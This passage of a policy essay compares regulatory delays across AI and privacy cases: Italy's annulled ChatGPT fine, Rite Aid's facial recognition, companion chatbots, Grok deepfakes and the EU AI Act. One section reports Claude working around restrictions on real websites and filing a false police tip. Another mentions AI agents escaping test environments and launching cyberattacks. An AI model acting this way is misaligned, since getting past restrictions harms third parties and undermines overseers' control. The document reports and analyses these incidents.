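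The Tribunale di Roma (2026), which eventually annulled the fine, set out the history of the case. On March 20, 2023, ChatGPT had a data breach. Press reports alerted the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, which on March 30 temporarily barred ChatGPT's developer, OpenAI, from processing the personal data of people in Italy. The Garante also objected to practices that dated from the launch. In its later decision, it mentioned false information about real people and the lack of any age check, although OpenAI intended the service for users over 13 (Garante Privacy, 2024).

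OpenAI's managers met the Garante on April 5 and offered in writing to cooperate, according to Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023). On April 11 the Garante suspended the ban and set conditions. Within weeks OpenAI had added a privacy notice, an age check and a way for people to opt out of having their data used for training, according to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026).

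The Garante began formal proceedings against OpenAI in January 2024 and decided on a €15 million fine that November, 19 months after its emergency order. It had found that OpenAI trained its models on personal data without first identifying a legal basis. It announced the fine on December 20, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With First AI GDPR Fine by Italian Privacy Body* (2024).

Judge Damiana Colla ruled for OpenAI on the first of its ten objections alone, that Italy's regulator, the Garante, was the wrong authority. Under the GDPR, the regulator in the country where a company has its EU base leads cross-border cases. OpenAI had no EU base when it released ChatGPT, so each country's regulator could act. The Garante opened its proceedings 20 days before Ireland's regulator formally recognized OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as its EU base on February 15, 2024. The Garante sent Ireland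 the violations it considered ongoing and kept the ones it considered finished.

Colla held that the Garante should have handed over the whole case, because it had not yet reached a final decision. She relied on a 2019 opinion from the joint board of Europe's data protection authorities, under which a pending case moves to the new lead authority. Because the opinion describes the problem as arising "mainly" with continuing violations, she read it as covering finished ones too. She also thought it would be backwards to decide whether a violation had ended before deciding which regulator could rule on it.

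A fixed rule makes it easier to know who is in charge, but *Establish, Then Escape?*, a legal analysis of the judgment, objects that Colla never showed how Ireland could punish conduct that was over before OpenAI had an Irish base. If Ireland can't, nobody can, and a company could launch across Europe without an office there, open one when a fine looked likely, and escape liability for the launch. About a dozen European authorities are investigating DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company with no EU base, and on this reasoning it could end all their cases by opening one. The board's opinion says that transferred cases continue under the new authority, so the board presumably expected that authority to be able to finish them, but the judgment didn't test this.

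The fine failed because it came too late. If the Garante had issued it before February 15, 2024, OpenAI's first objection would not have applied, though the other nine objections might still have succeeded. That deadline gave the Garante ten and a half months after the emergency order. When the court ruled, the Garante could still appeal, and no other European authority had issued a final decision about ChatGPT's launch.

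### Rite Aid, the slow case

Rite Aid, an American pharmacy chain, used facial recognition to identify suspected shoplifters from 2012 to 2020. According to the FTC, it compared customers with tens of thousands of photos, many of them low-quality images from security cameras and employees' phones. The system produced thousands of false matches. Employees who acted on these matches followed innocent customers, searched them or called the police. Rite Aid had not asked its vendors how well they had tested the technology, and it discouraged employees from telling customers about it.

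Reuters exposed Rite Aid's facial recognition system on July 28, 2020, in *Rite Aid deployed facial recognition systems in hundreds of U.S. stores* (Dastin, 2020). Anyone who knew what to look for could have found the evidence. Reporters visited all 75 Rite Aid stores in Manhattan and central Los Angeles and found facial recognition in 33 of them, according to Gizmodo Australia.

The FTC filed its complaint on December 19, 2023, as Bloomberg Law's *Rite Aid Banned From AI Facial Recognition by FTC After Misuse* (2023) reported. The discovery lag was about eight years and the FTC's response lag was almost 41 months, both longer than in the GoodRx case. The settlement banned Rite Aid from using facial recognition for surveillance for five years and required it to delete the photos and any algorithms built from them. Rite Aid told Chain Store Age that it had stopped using the technology more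 than three years earlier, before the FTC began investigating.

The long delay makes it unlikely that AI cases move quickly just because they involve AI. Rite Aid hid its system from its customers, much as hospitals hid the pixels on their websites, whereas millions of people were openly using ChatGPT within months of its release.

### Chatbots that act as friends, and Grok

In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies to explain how they test companion chatbots for harm to children. These chatbots imitate a friend or confidant. The companies included OpenAI, Meta and Character Technologies, which runs the chatbot service Character.AI. *Statement of Commissioner Mark R. Meador* (2025) cited the death by suicide of a 16-year-old ChatGPT user five months earlier.

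Five months is quick for the FTC, but the inquiry was a study, conducted under a power that lets the agency collect information without "a specific law enforcement purpose" (FTC, 2025). The FTC had not yet published the resulting report in June 2026 (Miller and Swift, 2026, *US FTC's study on chatbot industry could shape future legislation, Ferguson says*). The agency's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, expected the report to guide both legislation and the FTC's own cases.

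By October 2026 Character Technologies was in bankruptcy, and 40 attorneys general had asked for safeguards in any sale of the company, whose assets include users' private conversations about their mental health. Several states had started investigating it after a family filed a wrongful death lawsuit in 2024. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) notes that the company had recently restricted some features for minors, but because it did so voluntarily, a buyer could restore them. Many AI companies are young and may not exist by the time a regulator finishes a case against them. This serious risk of delay was less clear in the health tracking cases, though Monument could not pay its penalty and Rite Aid was also in bankruptcy when it settled.

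The response to Grok was the fastest of the four. Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, also has an account on his social network X. People used it to produce sexualized images of women and children. Ofcom, Britain's online safety regulator, contacted X on January 5, 2026, and gave it until January 9 to respond. Ofcom opened a formal investigation on January 12 (Mann, *Ofcom investigates X over Grok deepfakes*, 2026). Two days later, xAI restricted image editing for all Grok users. Ofcom welcomed the change but kept investigating (Reuters, *UK regulator says its X deepfake probe will continue*, 2026).

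Ofcom probably can't take most of the credit, because Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked Grok, India had sent X a formal notice, and French prosecutors had opened a criminal investigation (Simmons & Simmons, *Grok, generative AI and the UK Online Safety Act*). A fast response was also easier because the images were public, nobody had to prove what a hidden program was sending, and, according to Fortune (2026), Britain's Online Safety Act had been in force since March 2025.

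The problem continued after the January restrictions. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that an investigation had found explicit AI-generated images still on Grok's platform. Ofcom's next formal step would be a provisional decision, which CMS expected to take a few months, according to *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes?*. In September, Ofcom (2026) warned technology companies that they had weeks left to adopt measures against intimate deepfakes. In October, nine months after opening its investigation, Ofcom (2026) was still publishing updates on it.

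### Rules that apply before anyone is harmed

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, places duties on companies even if no regulator has shown that a product hurt someone. Its rules apply in stages.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| February 2, 2025 | Bans on a few uses, such as social scoring |
| August 2, 2025 | Duties for developers of general-purpose models, which can perform many kinds of tasks |
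| August 2, 2026 | The European Commission's power to enforce those duties |
| August 2, 2027 | Deadline for general-purpose models already on the market in August 2025 |
| December 2, 2027, postponed from August 2026 | Rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit decisions |
| August 2, 2028, postponed from August 2027 | Rules for high-risk AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices |

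The Commission can now demand information from the developer of a general-purpose model, test the model, and fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The developers of the most capable models must also assess serious risks and report serious incidents. The Commission got these powers 44 months after OpenAI released ChatGPT and a year after the developers' duties began.

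The Commission proposed the two postponements in November 2025 but did not propose delaying its powers over general-purpose models. In May 2026, Parliament and the member states reached a political deal to change the Act. DLA Piper's *Innovation Law Insights* (2026) called the deal the first real political acknowledgment that the original law had created major problems in practice. The high-risk rules, which cover AI systems used to screen job applications, will now take effect five years after ChatGPT's release.

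Two American states have passed laws that require developers of the most advanced models to report certain incidents, though neither law lets individuals sue. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has applied since January 1, 2026. A developer has 15 days after discovering a "critical safety incident" to tell the state's Office of Emergency Services, and 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, gives developers 72 hours to report and is due to take effect on January 1, 2027.

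These deadlines are far shorter than the time hospitals took to report their pixels, but they too depend on the company recognizing the problem. In California, the 15 days start only when the developer discovers the incident.

### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

A recent case at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, shows how much can depend on that discovery. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on October 9, 2026, reports that during tests and internal use, Claude took unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies. In most cases the model had met a restriction and worked around it instead of stopping.

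In July, the model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) and The Business Times reported that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable."

Two months is short compared with the 54 to 66 months that Houston Methodist's pixel ran before anyone exposed it. Anthropic also disclosed the incident itself and suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations, a broader change than most hospitals made before anyone sued. Anthropic described the impact as minimal, and the tip had been marked as spam.

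But the police had the evidence all along and apparently didn't know what it was. A false tip from a model looks much like a false tip from a person, and only Anthropic had the records to connect it to a test. Outsiders also can't check whether Anthropic found every such action. With a pixel, a reporter could repeat the hospital's test independently.

California's reporting duty would probably not have helped. The law reserves "critical safety incident" for events such as a death or injury after a developer loses control of a model, or a model deceiving its developer in a way that materially raises the risk of a catastrophe. A spam tip almost certainly doesn't qualify. If companies had to report every odd thing a model does, an emergency office would soon have more reports than it could read. Still, harmless incidents can reveal a weakness in testing before it causes a serious incident. Requiring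 companies to log them and periodically show the log to a regulator might provide most of the benefit.

CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* reported on September 30, 2026, that the FTC had opened an investigation that summer into the risks AI poses to consumers. It noted that Anthropic and OpenAI had each disclosed cases of AI agents escaping test environments and carrying out cyberattacks. Here too, the public evidence started with what the companies chose to report.

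### What a delay of several years means now

The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real, paid freelance projects at least as well as the professionals who did them. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, more than sixteen times the best rate 13 months earlier.

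If a journalist had exposed a harmful AI agent in October 2025 and the FTC took 35 months to bring a case, as it did with GoodRx, the case would arrive in September 2028. About a year into that wait, the evidence would already be about an agent that failed at nearly all paid work, while its successors could complete two projects in five.

The index measures useful work, not danger, so it can't show that harm will grow at the same rate. It does suggest how quickly a regulator's understanding of a product can become outdated. Owners have little reason to let an agent work unsupervised if it rarely finishes a project, but they may give one that succeeds 41% of the time access to email accounts, payment systems and customer records. That access creates opportunities for harm that the original investigation would not have covered.

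How much a delay in enforcement matters depends on what the remedy says. An order to fix one model's responses may be useless once the company has replaced the model. The ban on GoodRx sharing health data for advertising applies whichever pixel the company uses, and would remain useful however much the technology improved. Duties that govern a company's conduct seem to be the best protection against the pacing problem.

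The American tracking record suggests that a government remedy comes 18 to 41 months after the first public evidence. At that pace, a company exposed in December 2026 would face a remedy between June 2028 and May 2030. Rite Aid's settlement came at about the slow end of this range, and Italy's fine, which a court later annulled, came near the fast end. A few cases can't support a precise forecast, and the range leaves out every practice that regulators never pursued. But planning for a final remedy within a year would be optimistic, even if the first official letter arrives within days.

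### Where AI differs from a pixel

The pixel record may make AI oversight look easier than it is. Anyone with a browser could see what a hospital's website sent to Meta. People can test a chatbot's answers in much the same way, which helps explain the quick response to Grok. But they can't see the training data, the company's own test results or what its agents do inside the company. Much of the most important evidence about AI is hidden in this way.

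Harms from AI can also be more sudden. A pixel discloses a little information about each visitor, so another year of delay mostly means that more people suffer a similar harm. That harm matters and is hard to undo, since nobody can be certain that a diagnosis sent to Meta has been forgotten and deleted. But a cyberattack can do most of its damage in a day, and a settlement can't reverse any deaths it causes. Enforcement that comes three years later is close to useless against such an attack, so only oversight already in place can help in time.

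Other differences make AI easier to oversee. Few officials thought about the Facebook Pixel in 2017, but in 2026 chatbots have drawn an FTC study, a separate FTC investigation of AI developers and nearly 100 state bills. The law also requires more of AI developers in advance. HIPAA was already in force when hospitals installed pixels, but it didn't require them to report their trackers to a regulator or test what the trackers sent. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate them and report serious incidents.

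Regulators can give an AI product attention without taking enforcement action. About a dozen authorities are investigating DeepSeek, and several European regulators opened files on ChatGPT in 2023 without reaching a final decision. More information will help regulators discover problems sooner, but the later stages may take as long as before.

### Which levers could carry over

Temporary orders have the best record so far. Italy's emergency ban led OpenAI to make changes within weeks, while the fine led to none. In August 2024 Ireland's regulator asked a court to urgently stop X from using Europeans' public posts to train Grok. X agreed to a permanent suspension, and the case was over by September. Meta had paused its own plan to train AI on Europeans' posts in June 2024, after talks with the same regulator. Cross-Border Data Forum reports that when Meta resumed nearly a year later, it had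 added better notices, easier ways to object and technical safeguards.

These orders worked partly because the companies wanted to keep operating in Europe. A small developer that publishes its model for anyone to download may have little to lose by ignoring an order, and it can't recall copies people have already downloaded. Temporary orders also settle few legal questions. OpenAI changed ChatGPT in 2023, but Europe's courts have still not ruled on whether it had a legal basis for training on people's data.

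Changing a vendor's defaults did a lot to limit what health websites sent to Meta, and it should be even more effective for AI services that run on the developer's own servers. In January xAI could restrict image editing for every Grok user at once, without waiting for thousands of clinics to update their websites. It could remove the restriction just as quickly, so a regulator that relies on a changed default needs to keep testing it. The June report on Grok suggests that journalists will sometimes do this first.

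Regulators could do much of that testing themselves. Ofcom can ask a chatbot for an illegal image without a subpoena, although it may need legal permission to create the image. For agents and unreleased models, regulators would also need access to logs and internal evaluations. The Commission could get that access through its new power to request information and evaluate general-purpose models. Regulators will still need staff who can interpret this material.

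Private suits over AI can start quickly, as the AI transcription cases did. Mills (2026), in *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules*, reports settlements in five wrongful death cases involving companion chatbots and notes that California's SB 243 lets individuals sue the makers of such chatbots without waiting for a regulator. This right is useful when agencies are slow, but after California's pen register suits, legislators have good reason to limit such rights to cases of real harm.

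### The case against hurrying

In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, Ambrose (2026) argues that legislators are repeating mistakes they made with social media. She thinks age verification, content restrictions and bans are ineffective and can cut children off from useful tools. She also worries that state bills will create conflicting rules that are expensive to follow and don't make children safer. She prefers parental controls, industry standards and narrow safeguards against documented harms.

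The concern about evidence is reasonable. Ferguson similarly said that the debate over companion chatbots relied heavily on anecdotes and prominent incidents. A few terrible cases can establish that a product is dangerous for some users without showing which safeguard would have helped. But the pixel record weakens the case for waiting for documented harm. Libert and others had documented tracking on health websites for years before regulators acted. If companies hold most of the evidence, waiting for it also rewards the companies that don't look for it.

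A rushed penalty can also fail in court. Days before the Rome ruling, a Luxembourg court annulled a €746 million GDPR fine on Amazon. It largely upheld the findings of violations but ruled that the regulator had not properly assessed Amazon's fault or whether the fine was proportionate. The regulator then had to reconsider its 2021 decision five years later, and more care at the start would probably have saved time.

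The same caution applies less to temporary measures. If the Garante had been wrong about ChatGPT in March 2023, people in Italy would have lost access to a chatbot for a few weeks, a real but limited harm. If a regulator is wrong to wait, the harm depends on what the product does in the meantime, and it could be much larger for an AI agent that can attack other computers. It therefore makes sense to require less proof for a short restriction than for a fine, provided that the restriction expires unless the regulator justifies it and that the company can challenge it promptly. Italy's order met part of this standard, since the Garante suspended the ban after 12 days when OpenAI agreed to make changes.
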